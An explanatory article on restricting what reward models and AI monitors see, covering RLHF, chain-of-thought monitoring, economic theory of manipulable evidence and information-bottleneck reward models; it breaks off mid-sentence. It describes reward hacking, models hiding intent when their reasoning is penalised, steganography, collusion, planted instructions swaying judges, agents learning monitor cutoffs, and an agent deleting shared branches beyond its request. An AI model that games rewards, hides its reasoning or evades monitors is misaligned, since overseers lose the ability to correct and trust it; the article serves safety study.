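# Restricting what overseers and reward models can see as a safety tool

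## What overseers see and what it means to restrict it

Companies that build large AI systems rely heavily on other AI systems to train and supervise them. During training, one model scores another's answers. After deployment, another model may monitor the system and flag or block actions that look dangerous. An *overseer* is any person or model that scores, criticises, approves or watches another model's work. An *input restriction* is a rule that deliberately withholds from an overseer information that the developer could provide. For instance, a developer might hide a model's reasoning from the system that scores its answers, or let a reviewer read an agent's commands but not its explanations.

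### Training a model on another model's scores

Developers first train a large language model on a vast body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The resulting model writes fluently but is not yet very useful. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model at this stage that was given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then drifted into old news items and facts about the calendar.

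Developers next train the model to imitate examples of questions with good answers, which teaches it the format. Quality is harder to teach, because people can usually recognise a better answer more easily than they can describe what makes it better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses comparisons. People pick which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer, and developers use those choices to train a *reward model*, which scores outputs. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

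*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a reward model as a neural network that maps an input text *x* and an output text *y* to a single number, *r*(*x*, *y*). That network is usually a language model too, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. In the standard formulation, known as the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers answer *y* to answer *y′*:

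$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y')\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training adjusts *r* until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

The language model, written π, then has to earn a high score without straying too far from its starting point, π<sub>ref</sub>:

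$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The last term measures how far the model's behaviour has moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy for human judgment. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes it this way. A model trained hard enough to raise the score may find answers that score well but help nobody. *Reward hacking* means getting a high score in ways the designers did not intend.

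The reward model does most of the grading. Lambert reports that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, then used it to score responses to 31,000 prompts during reinforcement learning. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks whether the answer is right. DeepSeek used this method at large scale to train its reasoning model R1.

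Developers restrict a reward model's inputs by choosing what *x* and *y* contain, which the formulas don't specify. The output *y* could be the final answer alone, or the answer with all the reasoning that led to it. The inputs could also include a note on who wrote the answer.

### Reasoning, actions and a request about branches

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reinforcement learning in effect searches for the reasoning that best helps a model reach a high-reward answer, without penalizing the reasoning itself. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) see an opportunity for safety because an overseer can read the reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but they warn that this opportunity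 may be fragile.

An *agent* is a model that can act as well as write. It acts by writing *tool calls*, which are structured text that the surrounding software carries out, such as a command to run or a request to fetch a web page. The software then adds the *tool result*, such as the command's output or the page's content, to the text the model works from, and the model takes its next step.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automatic reviewer that checks the actions of the company's coding agent. In one incident, a user told the agent to "clean up old branches". In git, the software most programmers use to track changes to code, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own computer, and others are on a server that the whole team shares. The request did not specify which ones to clean up. The agent listed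 the branches on the server, built a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the local branches.

An overseer of this one episode could receive any of the following:

- the user's request, all four words of it;
- the chain of thought, perhaps a passage in which the agent settles on what counts as "old";
- the answer, a closing message which tells the user that the job is done;
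- the actions, meaning the exact commands that list and delete the branches;
- the tool results, here the branch names that came back from the server;
- later outcomes, such as a colleague's discovery next week that unfinished work has gone;
- the author's identity, including whether the agent and the overseer are copies of the same model;
- other overseers' verdicts, for example a warning from a cheaper filter that checked the command earlier.

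Some overseers also use activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system that starts with probes on activations and adds a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

An overseer's needs depend on its job. A reward model returns a score for use in training. A *critic* returns written criticism, which a person or another model can weigh. A *monitor* reads an agent's record and flags or blocks misbehaviour, and its verdict need not be used in training. An action reviewer like the one in Claude Code is a monitor that delivers its verdict before the command runs. A *paraphraser* sits between the model that wrote a text and whoever reads it next, and rewrites the text to change the wording but keep the meaning. Unlike the others, it doesn't judge anything. The same language model could do any of these jobs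 under different instructions, so the job titles describe where the output goes rather than the kind of machine that produces it.

Here is one way a developer might divide the branch episode among them.

| Role | Receives | Does not receive | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The request and the closing message | The reasoning, the later outcome | A score for training |
| Critic | The request, the commands and the closing message | The reasoning, the reward model's score | A written objection: the user never mentioned the shared server |
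| Chain-of-thought monitor | The request, the reasoning, the commands and the tool results | The later outcome | A flag for a person to look at |
| Action reviewer | The request and the commands | The reasoning, the agent's explanations, the tool results | Permission or refusal, before the deletion |
| Paraphraser | One passage, such as the agent's reasoning | Everything else | The same content in new words |

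The overseer in each row of the table lacks some information. The reward model cannot distinguish an agent that removed a few stale local copies from one that wiped out a colleague's work if both end with the same cheerful message. The action reviewer can distinguish them, but it cannot see why the agent chose the server.

### Restrictions and ordinary limits

Overseers often lack information for reasons unrelated to safety. A monitor that reads every word of every session can become expensive. Privacy rules may prohibit reading customers' messages. When the overseer is a model, a long session may not fit in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take in at once.

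Outsiders also cannot see some models' full reasoning, because the developers do not disclose it. When OpenAI compared its models with those of other companies, it used outside models that give access to the whole chain of thought, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking.

One way to tell a restriction from a limit is to ask whether the designer would still withhold the information if the overseer could read and store everything. In Claude Code, a user's instruction such as "don't push" can disappear from the action reviewer's view when the software condenses a long session. This is a limit, because nobody intended the reviewer to lose the instruction, and Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to set a fixed rule instead. Anthropic also deliberately removes the agent's explanations, which is a restriction because it would presumably do so even if the reviewer had unlimited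 memory.

However, designers can have both safety and financial motives for restricting what an overseer sees. A shorter record may be safer, but it is also cheaper to read, so the safety argument for it deserves more scrutiny. If a monitor does better on short records, the missing text may have been misleading, or the monitor may just handle long records badly. A designer would want to know which before making the restriction a rule.

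### Withholding from the reward, withholding from a monitor

A developer can exclude a piece of text from the reward calculation and still show it to a monitor. Treating the two differently makes sense because the reward changes the model, while a monitor's report doesn't unless someone acts on it.

In the branches example, if the reward model reads the agent's reasoning and penalises any thought of deleting something on the shared server, training will favour versions of the agent whose reasoning contains no such thoughts. Some of those versions will leave the server alone, but others will delete the branches without mentioning it in their reasoning, and both avoid the penalty. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" during actual training did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. A monitor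 that reads the same reasoning and reports to a person does not create this pressure to hide intent.

Hiding the reasoning from the monitor as well would discard useful evidence. In almost every setting that OpenAI studied, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. For some texts, it makes sense to do the opposite and let the reward model see what the monitor doesn't. A reward model may need to read an agent's closing message, because a clear and accurate report is part of good work, while an action reviewer may judge better without the agent's account of itself.

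Keeping monitoring separate from reward takes some care in practice. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The same error affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. A monitor can also come to act as a reward without any error in the code, as happens if developers remove every episode it flags from the training data.

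Not everyone agrees that reasoning should stay out of the reward. *Learning to Be Monitored* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used rewards based on separate evaluations of a model's reasoning and its final answer, to encourage reasoning that mentions what influenced the answer. Measured monitorability generally improved. This does not contradict OpenAI's finding, which concerned punishing bad thoughts rather than rewarding disclosure, but it does mean that the rule "never train on the reasoning" is contested.

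*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the evidence the monitor is given. It depends on both the model and the monitor, so a model's monitorability can change when the monitor receives different inputs. Wang, Low, Che and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. They base this on two measures that they describe as imperfect proxies.

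The main measures of a monitor are two error rates. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of harmful cases that it misses. If 50 of 1,000 branch clean-ups would destroy somebody's work, a reviewer that blocks 40 of those 50, along with 19 of the 950 harmless ones, has a false negative rate of 20% and a false positive rate of 2%. Taking information away from the reviewer can raise or lower either rate.

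### The four aims

Developers and researchers restrict what overseers receive for four main reasons:

1. To block misleading features: a reward model that cannot pick up on an irrelevant trait, such as the length of an answer, cannot reward it.
2. To protect the judge from persuasion and attack: an agent's smooth excuse, or an instruction that a stranger planted in a web page, cannot sway an overseer that never reads it.
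3. To keep evidence honest: if the chain of thought earns no reward and no penalty, training puts no direct pressure on the model to disguise it.
4. To close hidden channels between models: paraphrasing can break up *steganography*, the hiding of a message inside text that looks ordinary, and concealing who wrote a text makes *collusion* harder, meaning cooperation between models against the purpose of the oversight.

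These aims can call for opposite treatment of the same text. Suppose the branch agent's reasoning includes the thought that the user would surely want the server tidied as well. An action reviewer might accept this as an excuse for the deletion, so the second aim favors removing it. For a chain-of-thought monitor, it is the best available evidence of how the agent came to overstep, and the third aim is to keep such passages truthful enough to be worth reading. Anthropic regards the two checks as complementary. The action reviewer can stop a harmful command from a model that conceals its reasoning, and the monitor can catch bad intent behind commands that look innocent.

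## When seeing less can improve a judgement

An overseer can ignore a useless passage, so it isn't obvious why removing the passage would help. Two classic results, one from statistics and one from economics, make this objection precise, but both rest on assumptions that real overseers often violate. Seeing less could improve an overseer's judgement when those assumptions fail.

### The case for showing everything

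In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), Blackwell asked when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose. He described a source by the probability of each observation in each state of the world. Source A is *more informative* than source B if, in every decision problem, a person who observes A can match any expected losses that a person who observes B can achieve. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever random noise alone could turn A's observations into ones with the same probabilities as B's in every state. Economists call that operation *garbling*.

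Extra information can't hurt a monitor, because the monitor can always ignore it. Suppose a monitor has a test for whether an action is harmful, and the test is right 90% of the time. Flipping each result with a probability of one in four would lower its accuracy to 70%. A monitor with the 90% test could do this flipping itself, so it could do anything a monitor with the 70% test could do. But no amount of random flipping would turn the 70% test into the 90% one.

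In the 1951 paper, Blackwell proved the converse only for problems with two possible states, but in 1953 he extended it to any finite number. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the modern form of the theorem, in which the two conditions are equivalent for all Bayesian decision makers, meaning those who update their beliefs by the laws of probability.

Deleting part of a record is also a garbling. A monitor that reads an agent's commands and its reasoning could reproduce every verdict of a monitor that reads only the commands. The theorem does not rank the commands alone against the reasoning alone, because nobody could reconstruct either from the other.

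Blackwell assumes an ideal judge that knows the true probabilities, works out the best response without error and reads the evidence without spending time or effort. He also assumes that the judge's decisions don't change the evidence. That last assumption is reasonable for a geologist who studies rock samples, but less so for a reward model, whose scores change the system that writes the next batch of answers.

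Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, allowed for a party that reacts. He studied a *principal*, who delegates a task, and an *agent*, who carries it out with an effort that the principal cannot see. Economists' agents are usually people or firms, but a developer training a model is in roughly the principal's position. The principal observes an output *x*, which depends on both effort and luck, and pays the agent according to a contract. Holmström asked whether the contract should also depend on a further signal *y*, such as a supervisor's impression. His answer, now known as the *informativeness principle*, is that the best contract uses *y* unless the following equation holds:

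$$f(x, y; a) = g(x, y)\, h(x, a)$$

Here *f* is the probability density of output *x* and signal *y* when the agent takes action *a*. If the equation holds, the action affects only the factor *h*, which doesn't contain *y*, so anyone who knows *x* learns nothing more about the action from *y*.

One of Holmström's examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. The machine can also stop because of a component he doesn't control, so a principal who finds out which component failed can write a better contract. In accident insurance, if a customer's precautions affect the chance of an accident but not the size of the damage, a risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed deductible and ignore how large the damage was. Any informative signal has some value if it is free, however noisy it is.

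Economists rely heavily on this result. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports a common belief that the result is the most robust finding in the literature on moral hazard, the problem of motivating someone whose actions are hidden.

Holmström's informativeness principle also assumes that the principal commits to a contract before the agent acts, that both sides see the signal, that the agent dislikes risk, and that the contract can take any form. Holmström noted that an informative signal may bring no improvement if the principal will only consider simple contracts, such as linear ones. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), he wrote that the principle captures the logic of a model in which the agent chooses only how hard to work.

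Holmström's agent responds to the contract, and more information still helps. So we can't justify hiding information from an overseer just because a model will adapt to whatever the overseer scores.

### When the judge is the weak point

Less information can improve a judgement under at least five conditions:

- The judge has learned a false correlation and acts on it.
- The judge cannot ignore what it reads, because the text persuades it or there is too much of it.
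- The judged party can alter the evidence, and does so more as the score depends on it more.
- The principal cannot commit to how it will use what it learns.
- Rewards or penalties follow a crude rule, such as a sharp threshold.

To illustrate the false correlation, suppose a judge has to decide whether answers are correct. It can see the result of a calculation check that is right 80% of the time, and whether the answer sounds confident. In its training data, tone matched correctness 90% of the time, so the judge goes with tone whenever the two conflict. In use, tone is unrelated to correctness, so the judge is right only 50% of the time. A judge that never saw the tone would be right 80% of the time.

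This example doesn't contradict Blackwell's theorem, which assumes a judge who knows the true probabilities. Such a judge would have noticed that tone was no longer a reliable signal. An alternative remedy is therefore to retrain the judge on better data and leave its inputs alone. Removing the feature makes more sense when the developer can't collect such data or can't tell which features are misleading. Reward models with an information bottleneck are meant to discard such features through compression.

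Persuasion and overload break Blackwell's argument at a different step, the assumption that a judge can always disregard information after seeing it. A person who has heard a moving excuse may be unable to judge as if they hadn't. A language model also receives evidence and instructions as the same kind of text, so a passage in the record can change how the model treats the rest. An overloaded judge has the decisive line in front of it but misses it among thousands of others. Researchers have measured how much either problem impairs real overseers by showing monitors less of the record.

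### When the judged party can fake the evidence

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, studied evidence that becomes less informative as people rely on it. For example, website owners adjust their text because search engines rank sites by it, and some students study to the test because colleges admit students on test scores. The evidence becomes less informative because people game it to different degrees. If every website inflated its apparent relevance by the same amount, the search engine could subtract that amount and lose no information.

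The following illustration uses their model. Each answer has a true quality *q*, which the scorer wants to match, and a scope for gaming *g*, which is how easily that answer can be made to look better than it is. The two are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The scorer sees only a feature *x*, say how thorough the answer looks, and gives the score *w*·*x*, where *w* is the weight it puts on the feature. Gaming grows with that weight:

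$$x = q + k\,w\,g$$

The constant *k* measures how easy the feature is to manipulate. The score is then *wq* + *kw*²*g*, which differs from *q* by −(1 − *w*)*q* + *kw*²*g*. Squaring the difference and averaging gives the scorer's error:

$$L(w) = (1-w)^2 + k^2 w^4$$

The term (1 − *w*)² is the cost of giving real quality too little credit, and *k*²*w*⁴ is the cost of rewarding gaming.

A naive scorer fits its weight to answers written before anyone had a reason to game the score. In those answers *x* equals *q*, so it chooses a weight of 1. Gaming then begins, and the scorer refits on new data. With *k* = 1, the best-fitting weight is now 0.5. The lower weight reduces gaming, so the next refit gives 0.8. Later refits give 0.61 and then 0.73, and the weight settles near 0.68. A scorer that anticipated gaming would instead choose the weight that minimises *L* and keep it.

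| How the scorer treats the feature | Weight, *k* = 1 | Error, *k* = 1 | Weight, *k* = 2 | Error, *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts it fully | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 4.00 |
| Refits after gaming | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Never sees it | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

When *k* = 2, a scorer that never sees the feature has a quarter of the error of one that trusts it fully, but about twice the error of either refitting or committing. Comparing only the scorer that never sees the feature with the one that trusts it fully would make removing the feature look like the best option.

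The committed scorer goes below 0.68 because a lower weight discourages gaming, which improves the data. A weight of 0.68 already makes the best use of the existing data, so a small reduction loses almost no accuracy on that data, and the improvement from reduced gaming outweighs the loss. Frankel and Kartik proved that the best committed weight is always lower than any positive weight at which refitting settles.

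They also proved that the best committed weight never reaches zero. In the illustration, the slope of *L* at *w* = 0 is −2 for every *k*, so a small enough weight always gives a lower error than no weight. Even with *k* = 10, where full trust gives an error of 100, a committed weight of about 0.16 reduces the error to 0.77. Refitting is less dependable at this *k*. The self-consistent weight of 0.2 would give an error of 0.80, but a scorer that fully refits each round never settles there and ends up swinging between weights of about 0.01 and 0.99.

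In this model, a developer can't improve a refitting scorer's judgement by blurring the feature instead of hiding it. Added noise lowers the feature's weight, *w*, as intended, but the scorer's error after refitting has settled is 1 − *w*, so the error rises. Infinite noise is equivalent to hiding the feature completely.

How much commitment helps depends on who does the gaming. In the illustration it reduces the error by only about a tenth, but the gain can be far larger if low-quality answers have the most scope for gaming, which seems likely. Frankel and Kartik give an extreme case in which a refitting scorer does barely better than a blind one, while a committed scorer is almost perfect.

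The advice to use less weight can also reverse if gaming produces something the developer values. A student who studies just to pass the test may still learn some of the subject, and an AI model that pads its answers with checks might actually carry them out. In the theoretical model, an overseer who sees several features should cut the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. For a credit score, this could mean relying more on the length of a borrower's credit history and less on how much of their available credit they are using now.

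### When the principal cannot promise to look away

A scorer that has committed to a weight of 0.59 has a reason to break that commitment once the answers arrive. A weight of 0.74 would fit those answers better, cutting the error on that batch from 0.29 to 0.26. But if the people or models being scored expect the switch, they will game the score more, and the scorer returns to a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.32. Competition makes the commitment even harder to keep, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit data loses business to banks that don't.

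Economists have found several situations in which a principal who can't resist using information would be better off without it. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that cheaper information about an agent's performance can weaken the agent's incentives by making the principal's threats harder to believe. Suppose a manufacturer tells a supplier that one late delivery will end the contract. If it is expensive to find out why a delivery was late, the manufacturer will probably carry out the threat. If it can inspect the supplier's factory at no cost, it may learn that the supplier is basically competent and prefer to renegotiate. The supplier foresees this and has less reason to be punctual.

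Better monitoring can also make a principal too harsh. Zhu (2018) considered monitoring whose results only the principal sees. Some kinds of extra information would let the principal extract a lot of effort, but very inefficiently. It would like to promise not to do this, but the promise isn't credible because nobody else can check what it has seen. The two sides therefore agree at the outset on a contract that limits punishment. Effort falls, and the principal ends up worse off than with poorer monitoring.

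These arguments apply only partly to AI training. A developer can fix a reward function in code before a run starts, which is a firmer commitment than most employers can make. Reinforcement learning also responds to the scores a model actually receives, whether or not the model believes a threat. A closer equivalent of Crémer's problem is an overseer that scores bad behaviour leniently after reading a good excuse. If this happens often enough, training reinforces the behaviour. A developer can commit to ignoring such excuses by withholding them from the overseer.

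When the reward rule is crude, better information can do harm even if the principal keeps every promise. Cowen and Glazer (1996), in *More monitoring can induce less effort*, looked at agents whose pay drops sharply once observed shirking passes a critical level. Better information may increase their shirking, because an agent no longer needs the safety margin it would leave below that level if the measure were noisy. A monitor that blocks everything above a fixed suspicion score could create the same incentive if the agent can learn the cutoff. Holmström's principle doesn't apply here because it assumes the principal is free to choose any contract, and such a principal could smooth out the drop.

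### Seeing the action or seeing the result

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asked which information a principal should avoid. In his model, the agent is an expert, such as a fund manager or an official, who wants to appear able. The expert receives a private hint about the state of the world and chooses an action, which succeeds if it matches the state. Prat compared a principal who sees only whether the action succeeded with one who also sees the action.

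In his example, two states, 0 and 1, are equally likely, and half of all experts are good. A bad expert's hint is a coin flip. A good expert's hint is always correct in state 1 but is a coin flip in state 0. A hint of "1" is therefore a sign of ability. An expert who gets it has a 60% chance of being good, compared with one in three for an expert whose hint is "0".

Suppose the principal sees the action and expects experts to follow their hints. An expert who chooses 1 looks at least as good as one who chooses 0 in either state, and strictly better if the state is 1. So even an expert with the hint "0" has a reason to choose 1. The experts then stop following their hints and all make the same choice. The principal gets the right action half the time and learns nothing from the choice about who is good.

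If the principal sees only success or failure, the expert's best way to look able is to succeed, and the expert is most likely to succeed by following the hint. The expert then takes the right action 5/8 of the time, and the principal also learns something about the expert.

Concealment helps only when one hint is much stronger evidence than the other that the expert is good. If a good expert in the example also recognised state 0 at least three times out of four, the principal could watch the action without causing conformity, and would benefit from it. The principal therefore has most reason to promise not to look in the cases where looking after the choice is made would be most informative.

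Prat connected his result to other researchers' finding that American pension funds had lower returns than mutual funds, even though professional investors watch the pension funds closely and ask managers to explain their strategies. The finding fits the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

A language model rewarded for seeming competent could similarly learn to give the answer that a strong model would be expected to give. But Prat's remedy hides the action and keeps the consequence visible, so it doesn't support hiding outcomes from an evaluator. In his model, the better the principal can observe consequences, the more safely it can observe actions too. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, found that even observing consequences can do harm. An expert who knows that the principal will see the result can be pushed towards the action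 most likely to be correct, which is a bad policy when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. A reviewer deciding whether to let an agent delete files faces this problem, since a wrong approval may do far more harm than a wrong refusal.

Crémer (2010), in *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard*, showed that cutting the flow of information between a principal and an agent can also strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows.

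### Reasons to go all the way to zero

In Frankel and Kartik's model, a scorer that can commit to a scoring rule in advance gains from putting less weight on a manipulable feature, but never from ignoring it entirely. Many of the restrictions developers use hide information completely, so they need another justification, and there are several possible ones.

The feature may be redundant. If a program can check whether a mathematical answer is correct, and the developer wants to reward only correctness, the answer's style adds no useful information, so its weight under Holmström's condition is zero.

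Rewarding one thing can draw effort away from another. In his lecture, Holmström described an employee who divides time between sales, which the employer can measure perfectly, and the firm's reputation, which it can hardly measure at all. The employer does best to offer no incentive on sales if the two tasks compete directly for the employee's time, reputation is essential, and the employer has no measure of it. Holmström cited the American bank Wells Fargo, which paid $185 million in penalties after sales targets led some managers to open accounts that customers had not asked for.

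A developer may be unable to set a neural reward model's weight on a feature to a chosen value such as 0.42, because training determines that weight, often from data collected before any gaming. If the developer can't refit the model either, hiding the feature is the better option in the *k* = 2 illustration, with an error of 1.0 instead of 4.0. This argument weakens as fresh comparisons become cheaper to collect.

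An instruction hidden in a web page may control the judge's whole verdict rather than just bias its score, and the model of a feature with a single weight doesn't describe that. Information shown to an overseer could also leak to the model it oversees. Prat made a similar point about voters, who may prefer not to know military secrets because hostile countries would learn them too.

Finally, a separate monitor may need evidence that nobody has gamed. When the scorer puts no weight on *x*, nobody has a reason to game *x*, so it reveals *q* exactly. The monitor could then read *x* and make no errors, provided that its verdicts never feed back into the reward. This is probably the most important reason for keeping a chain of thought out of the reward, but the illustration supports only making the weight very small, not necessarily zero. At *k* = 1 and a weight of 0.05, the monitor's squared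 error would be just 0.0025. Justifying a complete ban requires the further claim that even slight pressure teaches a model to disguise its reasoning, or else the practical argument that a ban is easier to verify. It is much easier for an auditor to check that the reward code never receives a text than to check that a neural network gives the text a weight of 0.05.

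## Reward models built to ignore misleading features

Developers can't set a neural reward model's weights by hand, so researchers have tried to train reward models to ignore misleading features such as length or flattery. The most direct attempt compresses each answer through an *information bottleneck*, which is trained to keep what predicts people's choices and discard the rest.

### How misleading features get into the score

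The comparisons that train a reward model record which answer people preferred but not why. Any feature more common in preferred answers helps predict the choices, so training builds it into the score.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a data collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list, people picked it 65.5% of the time. When only one used technical jargon, they picked it 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model with no other information about the answers would best fit these choices by giving lists a bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64 points, and jargon a bonus of about 0.18.

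Bonuses of this size do little harm when people or an untrained model write the answers. They do more harm under reinforcement learning, because a language model can earn the list bonus on every prompt, and formatting a list is easier than finding a better answer. A model can also earn reward by padding its answers, which *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes as the most common form of reward hacking in practice.

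Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how far reward models had departed from human preferences by using a language model to exaggerate one feature of an answer at a time. For example, the model turned a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". It then rewrote the text back, so that both versions carried the same traces of rewriting, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time and the wordier version higher 60.1% of the time. Their rankings differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs across five features, and on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness.

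Flattery followed a different pattern. The reward models chose flattering answers no more often than people did, but chatbots acting as judges chose them about 75–85% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for people.

Other researchers have identified more features that may mislead reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests for seven superficial features, including an assertive tone and appeals to authority. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that scores correlate with how closely an answer resembles the style of particular language models. The effect explains about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4–16% for individual models.

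### Squeezing the answer through a bottleneck

An ordinary reward model is a language model with one extra layer, which turns the network's internal summary of a prompt and answer into a score. The summary contains thousands of numbers, and the layer can use any of them. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, inserted a narrow, noisy channel between the summary and the score.

Their *encoder* reads the prompt and answer, *x*, and produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each of up to 128 numbers. The compressed representation *s* is a random draw from that distribution:

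$$s = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

A small network *g* then computes the score from *s* alone. The noise limits how much information reaches *g*. If the means for two answers are close together relative to the spread, *g* can't reliably tell the answers apart.

Training has to decide which differences should survive the noise. Mutual information, *I*(*A*; *B*), measures how much knowing *A* reduces uncertainty about *B*. With *X* as the input, *S* as its representation and *Y* as the human choice, the objective is:

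$$\max \; I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y)$$

The first term measures how well the representation predicts which answer people preferred. The second measures everything else the representation reveals about the input. For instance, if *S* recorded the topic of a conversation, and the topic didn't help predict the choice, only the second term would grow.

Nobody can compute these quantities directly for text, so Miao and colleagues maximise a lower bound on the objective. The derivation has three steps:

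1. *I*(*S*; *Y*) is at least as large as the average log-probability that *g* gives to the choices people made, up to a constant.
2. *I*(*X*; *S* | *Y*) is no larger than *I*(*X*; *S*), because the encoder sees the input and not the choice.
3. *I*(*X*; *S*) is no larger than the average KL divergence between the encoder's distribution for each answer and a fixed reference distribution *r*, here a standard Gaussian.

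For a preferred answer *x*<sup>w</sup> and a rejected answer *x*<sup>l</sup>, this gives:

$$\max \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(g(s^w) - g(s^l)\big) - \beta\big(\mathrm{KL}[p(S|x^w)\,\|\,r] + \mathrm{KL}[p(S|x^l)\,\|\,r]\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry training objective, in which σ is the logistic function rather than the spread. The rest is a penalty for transmitting information. For each number in the representation, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero only when the mean is 0 and the spread is 1, making the number pure noise. Moving one mean from 0 to 1 adds 0.5 to the penalty, which a β of 0.1 reduces to 0.05, so the encoder should transmit a detail this way only if it improves the prediction by more than 0.05.

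Setting β to zero removes the pressure to compress, while a very large β gives every answer the same noise and makes the scores meaningless. Miao and colleagues chose β from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and the size of the representation from 32, 64 and 128. They got the best results on harmlessness prompts with the largest values, 0.1 and 128, so larger values may work even better.

This garbling could not help Blackwell's ideal judge, but it can help a reward model trained on a limited number of noisy comparisons. When less information reaches the score, the model has fewer accidental correlations to learn.

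### What happened in training

Miao and colleagues first ran a simulation in which a large reward model stood in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on preference labels from the large one, with and without flipping 25% of the labels, and then trained a language model against each smaller model. With an ordinary reward model, the smaller model's score kept rising but the large model's score eventually fell. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when labels had been flipped.

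The next experiment used real human preferences and a 7-billion-parameter chatbot. GPT-4 compared answers from the model trained with InfoRM to answers from models trained in other ways.

| Rival reward model | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts | AlpacaFarm prompts | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.5 / 12.0 | 54.2 / 13.3 | 45.1 / 23.5 | 70.4 / 11.6 |
| Ordinary, with KL penalty in training | 49.0 / 19.5 | 44.3 / 11.4 | 38.5 / 26.3 | 68.6 / 9.8 |
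| Ensemble of several | 43.1 / 23.8 | 49.3 / 15.9 | 37.3 / 24.9 | 61.4 / 10.5 |
| Several averaged into one (WARM) | 41.1 / 25.5 | 49.3 / 12.2 | 30.3 / 29.2 | 63.1 / 18.3 |

Each cell gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM won and lost. The rest were ties. On AlpacaFarm, whose prompts came from outside the dialogue training data, InfoRM was almost level with WARM.

GPT-4 is an imperfect judge and is known to prefer long answers. Models trained with InfoRM wrote shorter answers than those trained with the ordinary reward model, so this particular bias would have counted against InfoRM.

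The compression made almost no difference to accuracy on familiar data. InfoRM agreed with human choices on 73.7% of held-out helpfulness pairs, compared with 73.6% for the ordinary reward model. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, InfoRM's accuracy was 46.9% and the ordinary model's was 40.6%.

### Outliers as a warning sign

The compressed space can also help detect reward hacking. Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out answers that showed signs of hacking, such as excessive caution or repetitive text. On sixteen datasets, these answers tended to be outliers in the compressed space, far from anything the language model had written before reinforcement learning. The ordinary reward model's internal space was more scattered, and outliers there didn't reliably indicate hacking.

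Their Cluster Separation Index turns this into a number. It groups the new answers into clusters, measures the distance *d*<sub>i</sub> from each cluster's centre to the nearest old answer, and adds up the distances, weighted by the number of answers |*C*<sub>i</sub>| in each cluster:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i$$

In one run against the ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. The researchers suggest stopping a run when a change in the index is more than ten times the average of its earlier changes. They note that the index lags somewhat and requires the developer to keep generating answers to test prompts.

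In October 2025, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced this index with a statistical test and used the same idea to steer training. They measure how far an answer lies from the old answers with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how widely the old answers vary in each direction:

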